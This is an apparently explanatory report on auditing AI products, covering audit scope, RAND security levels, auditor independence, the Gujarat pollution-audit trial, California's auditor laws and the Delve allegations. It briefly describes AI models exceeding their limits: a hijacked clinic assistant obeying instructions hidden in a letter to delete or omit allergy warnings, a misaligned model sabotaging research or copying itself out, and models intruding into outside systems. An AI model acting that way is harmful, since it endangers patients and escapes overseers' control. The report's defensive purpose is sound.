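Clinics buy the whole assistant, so they want a claim about the whole, for example that a stranger's letter can't change a patient's record. That claim depends on every component whose failure alone would let the change through. The chance that at least one of these components fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. Suppose the evidence limits the gateway's failure rate to 0.1% and the connectors' to 1%. The limit for the two together is then 1.1%, and ten times as much work on the gateway would lower it only to 1.01%. Against an attacker who adapts, the connectors' 1% limit no longer holds, so the company has no figure for the whole assistant.

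Adding a second unaudited filter helps less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

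Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating critical functions in separate subsystems that are as simple as possible, because simple subsystems are easier to evaluate. They also cite UK nuclear industry guidelines that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protection mechanisms.

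The clinic could limit the connectors in a similar way. Its record system, which is outside the assistant, could give them an account that can read allergy warnings but can't delete or overwrite them. If a hijacked model sent delete commands, the record system would reject them. The company could then claim that the assistant cannot delete allergy warnings, even if it knew nothing about the quality of the model or the connectors. It would still need evidence that the record system enforces the permissions and that the connectors have no other access to the records.

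Isolation can't prevent all the damage the assistant could do in its ordinary work. An account that can book appointments can also book them wrongly. If a hijacked model leaves an allergy warning out of a summary, the warning is still in the record, but a nurse who relies on the summary may never see it. A firewall around the connectors would prevent neither error, because both use access that the clinic granted on purpose. Asking staff to confirm each change helps only if they read what they are confirming. The company should claim containment only for damage that would have to pass a barrier the attacker's text can't influence.

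### Two conventions for unaudited code

Cryptography has a strict convention for components that nobody independent has checked. Since 1995, NIST has run a programme with the Canadian government to validate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Independent, accredited laboratories test vendors' modules against a standard called FIPS 140, and modules that pass go on a public list. US federal agencies have to treat all other modules as useless, because NIST regards non-validated cryptography as "providing no protection" and considers the data "unprotected plaintext".

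An unvalidated module may well use the same cipher as a validated one. The rule saves each agency from judging the module's encryption itself, which is sensible because badly encrypted data can look just like well encrypted data. It also gives "validated" a precise meaning. A "FIPS validated" module has a certificate that the buyer can look up, whereas a vendor that advertises "FIPS compliant" encryption is usually stating its own opinion that the product follows the standard. Kratos' *NIST 800-171 Requirements for Validated Cryptographic Modules* presents validation as the critical distinction.

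Even a claim that a component is "validated" needs a date. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* put newly validated modules on the active list for five years. Modules validated under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, qualified for new federal systems only until 21 September 2026. A vendor that advertises "FIPS 140-2 validated" in December 2026 may be making a true claim, but the certificate no longer qualifies the product for new federal systems.

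Open-source projects often publish code with a notice that nobody has independently audited it and that people use it at their own risk, which leaves the choice to the user. Adding the notice costs nothing and doesn't delay the release. It works well for a programmer who can read the code or pay someone to do so, but not for a receptionist who has to use whatever software the clinic bought.

The strict rule works only if buyers can get validated alternatives. NIST admitted to a significant backlog in 2020, and AI has no comparable public list of validated models, so a clinic that refused every unaudited component would have no assistant. The company can still use both conventions. When its engineers decide what the connectors may do, they should assume, as NIST does, that the unaudited model offers no protection. The company's product description for clinics should include a plain notice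 beside each unaudited component, as part of a fuller statement of audit status.

### Can unaudited code be better than audited code?

An unaudited version of a component can be a better choice than an audited one, partly because approval takes time. Cisco, which sells products containing cryptographic modules, says that slow validation left customers choosing between an unvalidated version with security fixes and a validated version with known vulnerabilities. Cisco had an interest in faster validation, but the same problem arises with any audit that takes longer than the gap between releases. A clinic facing that choice would often do better with the unvalidated version that has the fixes.

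*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) takes the objection further, arguing that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, so that the claim doesn't rest on whether an approved process works. On this view, a developer with strong evidence and no certificate deserves more trust than one with a certificate and little else. That seems right, but it matters what each kind of evidence shows.

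Anyone can rerun public tests, which removes much of the doubt about whether the maker reported the results honestly. But publishing the tests doesn't make them any broader, and attackers can read them too. Anyone can also look for flaws in open-source code, but readers can't tell from the licence whether anyone competent has done so, or for which version.

A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a program has a stated property, such as that the connectors never send a delete command. It can cover every possible input, which 58,000 tests can't. Littlewood and Strigini cautioned that proofs can contain errors, though computer-checked proofs have since made this problem much smaller. They also cautioned that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. If the clinic's record system also treats an overwrite with a blank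 entry as a deletion, the connectors could still erase the allergy warning even though the proof is correct. Much of what can go wrong with a language model has no formal description. For example, nobody has defined a misleading summary precisely enough for a proof to rule one out.

An audit covers one version and one set of criteria, so it is little evidence of how the code compares with unaudited code. A clinic could reasonably prefer an unaudited connector with a relevant proof to one that passed an audit three versions ago. The maker of the unaudited connector should describe the proof as a proof and not use the word "audited".

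### Acceptable and misleading wordings

The acceptable wordings below are longer because they state the version, the tester and the limits of the work. The figures are invented. A misleading wording can bring legal penalties even when each word in it is defensible by itself.

| Acceptable | Misleading | What the misleading version hides |
|---|---|---|
| "An outside firm audited the access gateway and the logging service. The model, document store and connectors are tested but unaudited." | "Our AI assistant is independently audited." | Three of the five components |
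| "In May 2026 our own team sent 300 forbidden requests to version 4.2 of the connectors, which refused all of them. A failure rate of up to 1% on similar requests remains possible." | "Our connectors have a 0% failure rate." | The small number of tests, and who ran them |
| "Our filter stopped 297 of 300 attempts using the attacks listed here. We did not test new attacks." | "Our filter blocks 99% of attacks." | The attacks that nobody tried |
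| "Two of our engineers, with the source code, spent ten days trying to change records without permission. They did not succeed." | "No attack can change your records." | The limited effort, and the engineers' employer |
| "The record system refuses every attempt by the assistant to delete an allergy warning. The assistant can still leave a warning out of a summary." | "Patient data is safe even if attackers hijack the model." | The damage that isolation doesn't contain |
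| "We encrypt data with a FIPS 140-3 validated module. Its certificate number and version are listed here." | "We use FIPS-compliant encryption." | Whether any laboratory tested the module |
| "The code is public. We know of no independent audit." | "The code is open source, so experts have checked it." | Whether anyone has looked |

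## Setting the scope: which parts, which attackers, which version

The outside firm's audit covered the clinic assistant's gateway and logging service but not the other three components. Such choices often depend on the budget or on which team is ready first. It is better for the company to start by writing down the claim it wants the audit to support, because if it picks the components first, it will probably end up looking for a claim that fits them. It can then list the components and suppliers the claim depends on, name the attackers, choose the criteria, specify the version and period, and record every exclusion with its reason.

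### The claim and what it depends on

The claim should be one that evidence could disprove. "The assistant is secure" is too vague. The clinic company might instead choose "only people with a valid clinic login can use the assistant, and the log records everything it does", or "a stranger's letter cannot change a patient's record". An audit of the first claim would mainly examine the gateway and the log, while an audit of the second would mainly examine the connectors and the clinic's record system. Clinics probably care more about the second claim, but an audit of the gateway and log provides almost no evidence for it.

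To list the components, the company can trace one request from start to finish and write down every program, data store, business and person that handles it. It should then add anyone who can reach those parts without making a request, such as a support contractor, and any extra copies of the data, including easily forgotten ones such as last year's referral letters on a test server. If an item's failure alone could make the claim false, the company has to include that item in the scope or narrow the claim.

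### Naming the attacker with RAND's five levels

A system that keeps out a hobbyist may not keep out an intelligence service, so the scope has to specify the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, defined the best-known scale, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker with a rough size and budget. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints these sizes and budgets.

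| Level | Attacks it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider with sensitive access | Up to $1 million |
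| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists with state support, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It generally assigned a measure against a particular attack to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could plausibly carry out that attack. SL2 includes mandatory external reviews. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

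The levels are better for specifying an attacker than for deciding whether a company passes. RAND calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same company unless the scope also lists the measures they must check.

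RAND rates the feasibility of a single operation. Repeated operations raise an attacker's chances, just as repeated requests do against the connectors. The leading cyber nations can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, though not all against one company.

A security level applies to a particular asset, not a whole company. The 2024 levels cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. They leave out source code, training data, tampering and misuse through legitimate access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, which can leak in a brief conversation. They note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A company's claim to meet level 4 is therefore incomplete unless it says which assets it protects at that level.

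The clinic company holds no model weights, but it can still use the attacker classes. Its scope might name one capable professional who starts with no access and spends several weeks and $10,000 on the attack. That class doesn't include insiders, so the company should list a dishonest receptionist separately. It could exclude state hackers because it can't afford to defend against them, and a clinic that treats politicians would want to know about that exclusion.

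### Where frontier developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put frontier developers at roughly SL3 in mid-2026. On 4 December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. The difference matters because a company below SL3 may not reliably keep out criminal groups or its own disgruntled employees. On either account, neither company can count on stopping state hackers.

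A frontier developer that named state hackers in its audit scope today would probably get an unfavourable conclusion. This gives it a reason to name a weaker attacker, so readers should check which attacker the scope names before they read the result.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft's scope is wider than RAND's because it includes tampering and loss of service, and it treats a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems. The draft has no measures specific to misaligned models, but "SL5" already covers different things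 in the two documents.

### What each set of criteria leaves out

Auditors of AI products usually work from more general criteria. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is one for managing AI. In a SOC 2 report, accountants assess a service company's controls against criteria from their US professional body. OWASP, an open community of security specialists, publishes lists of common weaknesses in AI applications. NIST publishes voluntary frameworks for managing risk.

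| Criteria | What the examiner looks at | Does it test the model? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the organisation assesses security risks, chooses controls and corrects failures | No | Attacks specific to AI, unless the organisation lists them among its risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, impact assessments and suppliers for AI | No, though it covers whether the organisation has a process for testing | Any required level of resistance to attack |
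| SOC 2 criteria | Controls for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | No, unless the company includes a control that does | Categories the company didn't choose, and suppliers it carves out |
| OWASP lists | Weaknesses such as prompt injection and excessive permissions | Yes, if testers use the list to attack the running product | A pass mark, and most of the management around the product |
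| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | How the organisation governs, measures and manages AI risks | No, though it asks the organisation to do so | Pass marks and a certificate |
| RAND's levels | Protection of the weights | Only as a route to the weights | Most prompt injection, and misuse by people with legitimate access |

The two ISO standards and the SOC 2 criteria mostly concern the management around the model. A company could satisfy all three and still sell an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in letters. They are still useful to a clinic because they cover passwords, and a stolen support password could expose every patient's letters. But they leave much of the detail to the company. RAND warns that organisations can reach very different ideas of what robust security takes when a general framework lets them set their own requirements.

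The OWASP lists deal most directly with the model, but "tested against the OWASP Top 10" could mean one attempt per weakness. A useful scope also specifies who will attack, for how long and what counts as failure. NIST has also been adapting its security guidance to AI, and released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. CAISI, which is part of NIST, attacks running agents, but its hijacking tests measure how often attacks succeed and set no pass mark.

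RAND treats ordinary compliance as only one part of defending against a strong attacker. Meeting NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for government contractors, is one item on its long SL3 list. Meeting FedRAMP High, the top tier of a US government security programme for cloud services, is one item at SL4.

The company could have the clinic assistant's gateway and log audited against the access and logging parts of ISO/IEC 27001. For the connectors, it would do better to use its own written claim about patient records as the criterion and draw attacks from the OWASP lists.

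### Version, period and exclusions

The scope should give the exact version of each component, the model's standing instructions, and the permissions of each connector. A supplier may change a hosted model without changing its name, so the company should ask for a fixed version, or at least for notice of changes.

The scope also includes the period the audit covers. Some SOC 2 reports cover the design of controls on a single date, while others cover how the controls worked over several months. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The clinic company could write such conditions into the scope, for example that the conclusion lapses when the gateway gets a new way to log in.

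Every exclusion needs a reason, because different reasons have different consequences. Leaving out a component that can't affect the claim does no harm, but if the supplier refused access or the money ran out, the risk remains unexamined. ISO/IEC 27001 similarly requires an organisation to justify leaving out any of the controls in the standard's annex.

The table below gives an invented scope for the audit of the clinic assistant. The starting claim is that only people with a valid clinic login can use the assistant, and that the log records everything the assistant does.

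| Component | Owner | In or out | Reason | Effect on the final claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access gateway, version 3.1 | Clinic company | In | It checks the logins | None |
| Logging service, version 2.0 | Clinic company | In | It keeps the record | None |
| Support contractor's accounts | Contractor | In | They pass the gateway without belonging to clinic staff | The claim must mention the contractor |
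| Hosted model | Supplier | Out | The supplier refused access | No claim about how the model treats a hostile letter, or who at the supplier can read requests |
| Document store | Clinic company, on a cloud host's machines | Out | The company is about to change hosts | Someone may reach the letters without passing the gateway |
| Connectors, version 4.2 | Clinic company | Out | The budget ran out | The log may miss actions that the connectors fail to report |
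| Patient record system | Each clinic | Out | The company has no right to test it | No claim that the system blocks forbidden changes |

After these exclusions, the company can claim only that nobody except clinic staff and the support contractor can get through version 3.1 of the gateway, and that the log records every request that passes it. The company must drop "everything it does" from its claim because nobody examined the connectors. A clinic worried about a forged referral letter learns nothing about that risk from this audit. The company should probably audit the connectors next and ask one clinic to let the auditor test its record system, neither of which needs the model supplier's permission.

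### How scoping goes wrong

Sometimes the audit is genuine but covers something other than the product on sale. The clinic company might display its cloud host's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which applies to the host's data centres. Brundage and colleagues call mistakes like this "abstraction errors", in which someone judges a whole system by one part of it. A buyer can catch many of these errors by comparing the legal name, product and version on the audit document with those in the sales contract.

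A company may also exclude a supplier from an audit, which is called a carve-out. SOC 2 allows this. The report names the type of service the supplier provides, leaves out the supplier's controls, and lists the controls the company assumes the supplier has. A reader who sees a carve-out should ask for the supplier's own report and check that its dates overlap. The exclusion can leave a serious gap. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic traced three of its models' intrusions into outside systems to a misconfiguration inside a third party's evaluation environment. An audit limited to Anthropic's own systems would not have examined that environment.

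Internal use is harder to spot from outside. RAND lists internal deployment as one of five environments in which a developer must protect its models, alongside training, research, public access and installation on a customer's machines. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most dangerous models are probably internal ones. A developer may test versions without safeguards, study versions it deliberately trained to misbehave, and use models to help build other models. Phrases such as "production systems" or "customer-facing services" in a scope suggest that the auditor saw none of these. The clinic company has a smaller version of this problem if its engineers use a test copy of the assistant with real letters and without a gateway.

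An audit's scope can leave out access held by contractors. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release because of its hacking abilities and offered to about 40 companies. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter and documents Bloomberg had seen, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a third-party contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that they guessed the model's location from what an earlier leak had revealed about Anthropic's practices. The group had used the model regularly since, though reportedly not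 for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Even if that is right, an audit of Anthropic's core systems could have found nothing wrong while outsiders were using the model. An audit limited to theft of the weights could also have missed the problem, since the reports describe people using the model rather than copying it.

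The group doesn't fit neatly into RAND's classes either, because guessing a location takes little skill, but a contractor's credentials gave the group nearly an insider's access. A scope should therefore specify the attacker's starting access separately from skill and budget. Readers can check whether the scope includes vendor environments and accounts held by people outside the company, and ask whether the auditor tried to misuse one of those accounts. For the clinic assistant, the auditor could log in as the support contractor and see which clinics' letters that account can open.

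## Choosing an auditor who is independent

Once the clinic company has settled the scope, it has to choose an auditor. Every firm it approaches will probably call itself independent, but a firm that owns no shares in its client may still get half its income from that client. A buyer therefore does better to check each kind of tie separately. Most of the answers are in contracts that the buyer can ask to see.

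### Six ties to check

| Tie | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Do the firm, its staff or their close relatives own shares in the company? | The firm discloses its own holdings but not those of its staff |
| Fees | Who pays, how much and when, and what share of the firm's income comes from this client? | Part of the fee depends on the result, or the price is too low to cover the work |
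| Other services | What else has the firm sold to the company? | The firm designed, installed or ran something that it will now audit |
| Employment | Has anyone on the audit team worked for the company, and may they join it afterwards? | An auditor is discussing a job with the company during the audit |
| Control of methods | Who chooses the tests, and who keeps the notes? | The company can veto a test or change the notes |
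| Control of publication | Who decides whether outsiders see the conclusion? | The company may publish a good report and bury a bad one |

The clearest rule on ownership is in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations of AI. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under AEF-1, people should stay out of a company's evaluation if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. This rule will exclude some well-qualified people, because many specialists used to work for AI developers, which often pay staff partly in shares.

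Nearly all auditors take money from the companies they audit, so a fee does not in itself disqualify an auditor, but one that depends on the result should. The hope of repeat business can bias an auditor in the same way without appearing in any contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to give generous ratings.

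Selling other services to a client can compromise an auditor's independence. The auditor may earn more from those services than from the audit, so it has more to lose by offending the client, and it may end up checking its own work. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. That would be inconvenient for a small company, because the tester who found a flaw is often the best person to fix it. The clinic company could still hire that tester for the repair, but it would then need someone else to check the result. The same concern applies to larger deals, such as Anthropic's September 2026 partnership with Accenture to have evaluators work inside Anthropic. Accenture is a consultancy with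 many lines of business, so a reader of its evaluations should ask what else it sells to Anthropic.

Auditors who have worked with a company for a long time can also become lenient, even if they aren't seeking a job there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators between repeated engagements to reduce this bias.

A company's control over the auditor's methods is harder to judge, because the company has good reasons to restrict what an outsider does inside its systems. It may insist that the auditor use company laptops, work in limited sessions and let it log every action. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts such measures but warns that too much control over access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. A sensible limit is that the company may record which files the auditor opened but may not change what the auditor wrote about them.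 An auditor given only three days also has little choice of method, and Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 for reports that developers demand very short turnarounds.

The auditor and the company should agree on publication terms before the work starts, when neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

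### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from a two-year trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's environmental regulator and describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to have their emissions audited every year. The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Private auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

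Plants under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. They concluded that auditors were often skipping measurements and making up the readings.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

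- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

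Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. This let them compare reported pollution with measured pollution in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
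| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they still found higher reported pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. For a buyer, this suggests that an auditor's reputation may matter less than the terms on which the auditor works.

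### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also tested the four changes as a package, so the trial did not measure the effect of random assignment without back-checks, or of central payment without either of those. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments had a separate benefit.

Gujarat's approach may be harder to apply to AI. Two honest technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two honest security teams can attack the same connectors and find different flaws. Paying auditors for matching a second team would therefore partly reward luck. A hosted model may also change between the audit and the back-check. Gujarat had more willing auditors than it needed, which made random assignment easy. Its regulator also acted on what it learned, and in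 the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An accurate report on an AI system may go to people with no comparable power, so it might not lead to repairs.

One way around the measurement problem is to plant a known flaw and see whether the auditor reports it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar for evaluators, mixing test cases into ordinary work so that nobody knows which cases are real. If the clinic company put a faulty permission into a test copy of the connectors and the auditor didn't report it, the company would not know whether the auditor had missed it or kept quiet, but either would be a reason to find another auditor. A planted flaw shows only whether the auditor can find flaws of that kind.

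Infrequent back-checks can still matter. If an auditor falsifies results at ten clients, and each client has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The clinic company cannot create a central pool, but it can copy parts of the Gujarat system. It can agree a fixed fee with the auditor and pay it before seeing the conclusion. It can also let a group of client clinics choose the auditor from a shortlist, and tell the auditor that a second firm will repeat one test in five.

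Frontier developers could go further by paying into a shared fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the first money. Each auditor would then depend less on the developer it audits. But all the developers would still share an interest in lenient audits, and their own industry body would help set up the fund. Kalkar and colleagues propose a stricter version in which the law compels companies to pay, and a separate administrator selects, assigns and pays the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would have a role in governing the scheme. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from a guaranteed source of income, but their design is much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

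Some arrangements partly separate a reviewer from the company that funds it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm and choose the reviewer itself, with the firm paying. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

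### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supported both, called them complementary.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", so the first organisation may be designated after that date. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and can manage its conflicts of interest. An applicant may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but may not accept terms that tie payment to the result. It must have no operational or management dependence on that company and must reach its conclusions free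 from the company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in the organisation's own cybersecurity.

The law does not require developers to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit. An early draft would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by their systems. That would have made a certificate very valuable and created a market for lenient certifiers. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it.

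AB 1405 has more force, because from 1 January 2029 it bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A purely voluntary security audit may therefore fall outside the law. But if the clinic company sold its assistant in California, the gateway might help the assistant comply with state medical privacy rules, and an audit of the gateway could then be covered.

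| Tie | What AB 1405 requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and fees | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Reasonable pay from the company under audit |
| Other services | No audit of anything the auditor materially designed, built or ran for the client | Selling the client unrelated services, unless they impair independence |
| Past employment | A 12-month wait for anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit | Former employees from other parts of the company |
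| Future employment | No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client during the audit | Taking a job there as soon as the audit ends |
| Methods | Independent judgement, and recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist | The auditor's own methods where none exist |

An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature removed that rule. A buyer can include the same restriction in its contract with the auditor. The law also gives auditors no right to publish their conclusions. The auditor must give the client a report, which the client can keep private unless another law or an agreement requires publication.

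The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids two overlapping sets of rules, but clients' protection then depends on how well the profession enforces its rules.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that its witness called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. The witness said an auditor registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses would not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. The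 coalition called the bill "a good first step".

The Chamber had a point, since auditors can register without taking an examination. They supply contact details, any certifications, a description of their services and a standard operating procedure. The agency must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but some customers will still read "state-registered auditor" as a mark of quality. The enacted law is still better than a bare list of names because it sets independence rules, makes auditors keep their evidence for at least ten years, protects their employees who report violations, and lets the agency adopt further professional standards.

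But the agency may investigate only after it receives a report of a violation, and the law has no random back-checks like Gujarat's. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and they falsified readings when nobody was checking them. The agency could address much of the Chamber's objection by writing standards and having other auditors repeat a sample of the work, though it might need new legal authority to require the repeat audits.

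BSA, a trade group for software companies, made nearly the opposite objection to SB 813 in August 2026. It argued that designating verifiers before methods have matured could favour particular methods, and that policymakers should first decide where independent verification is necessary. This is a reasonable argument against fixing today's methods in law, but a weaker one against rules on fees and conflicts of interest, which don't depend on how auditors test a model.

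Connecticut passed a pilot in May 2026 that lets it select up to five verification organisations. Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April, only directs a state commission to study whether such organisations would be feasible and useful. Illinois has its own independence rules and will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

### The allegations against Delve

AB 1405 defers to accountants' own rules, and a dispute that began in March 2026 concerns whether auditors followed those rules. Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies get security reports and certificates, including SOC 2 reports, which accountants must sign. An anonymous writer who claims to work for one of its customers accused it of faking compliance. The writer's post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that the company generated the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms then approved them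 without real checks. It also alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

The accusations draw on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to draft audit reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the writer alleged audit conclusions were prepared before the observation periods ended and controls were marked as effective despite missing evidence. If this is accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real testing.

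Delve denies the claims. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by a company that sells compliance services, says that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Honest SOC 2 reports also share a lot of standard text, so this similarity alone doesn't prove they were false. Conclusions written before the customer had supplied any evidence would be more serious, but the leaked reports were drafts, and an auditor could in principle have tested everything and corrected the draft before signing it. The auditors' own working papers would be decisive because they would show what the auditors did before they signed. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*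 reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed, but neither event establishes that the reports were false. So far, a customer's anonymous account and a set of leaked drafts raise serious questions, and Delve disputes the account.

Delve's defence relies entirely on the auditors, so a customer relying on one of these reports would need to know what the auditors did. DeepDelver alleges that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms. If so, those firms may have depended heavily on Delve for work, and they could have lost far more business by offending Delve than by losing one client. The question about fees should therefore cover whoever referred the client as well as the client.

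A very low price is also a warning sign. According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000, which included an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, that would be $30 an hour. A price that low does not prove that anyone skipped the work, but in Gujarat, audit prices below cost were associated with invented readings.

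DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company, a customer, knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. When a vendor and its auditor both want a quick, clean report, the clinic that later relies on it may be the only party with a reason to object. A clinic that receives a SOC 2 report can write directly to the audit firm, using contact details from the accountancy board rather than from the vendor, and ask who did the testing and what they tested. It can also check that the auditor signed after the observation period ended.

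### Too few qualified auditors

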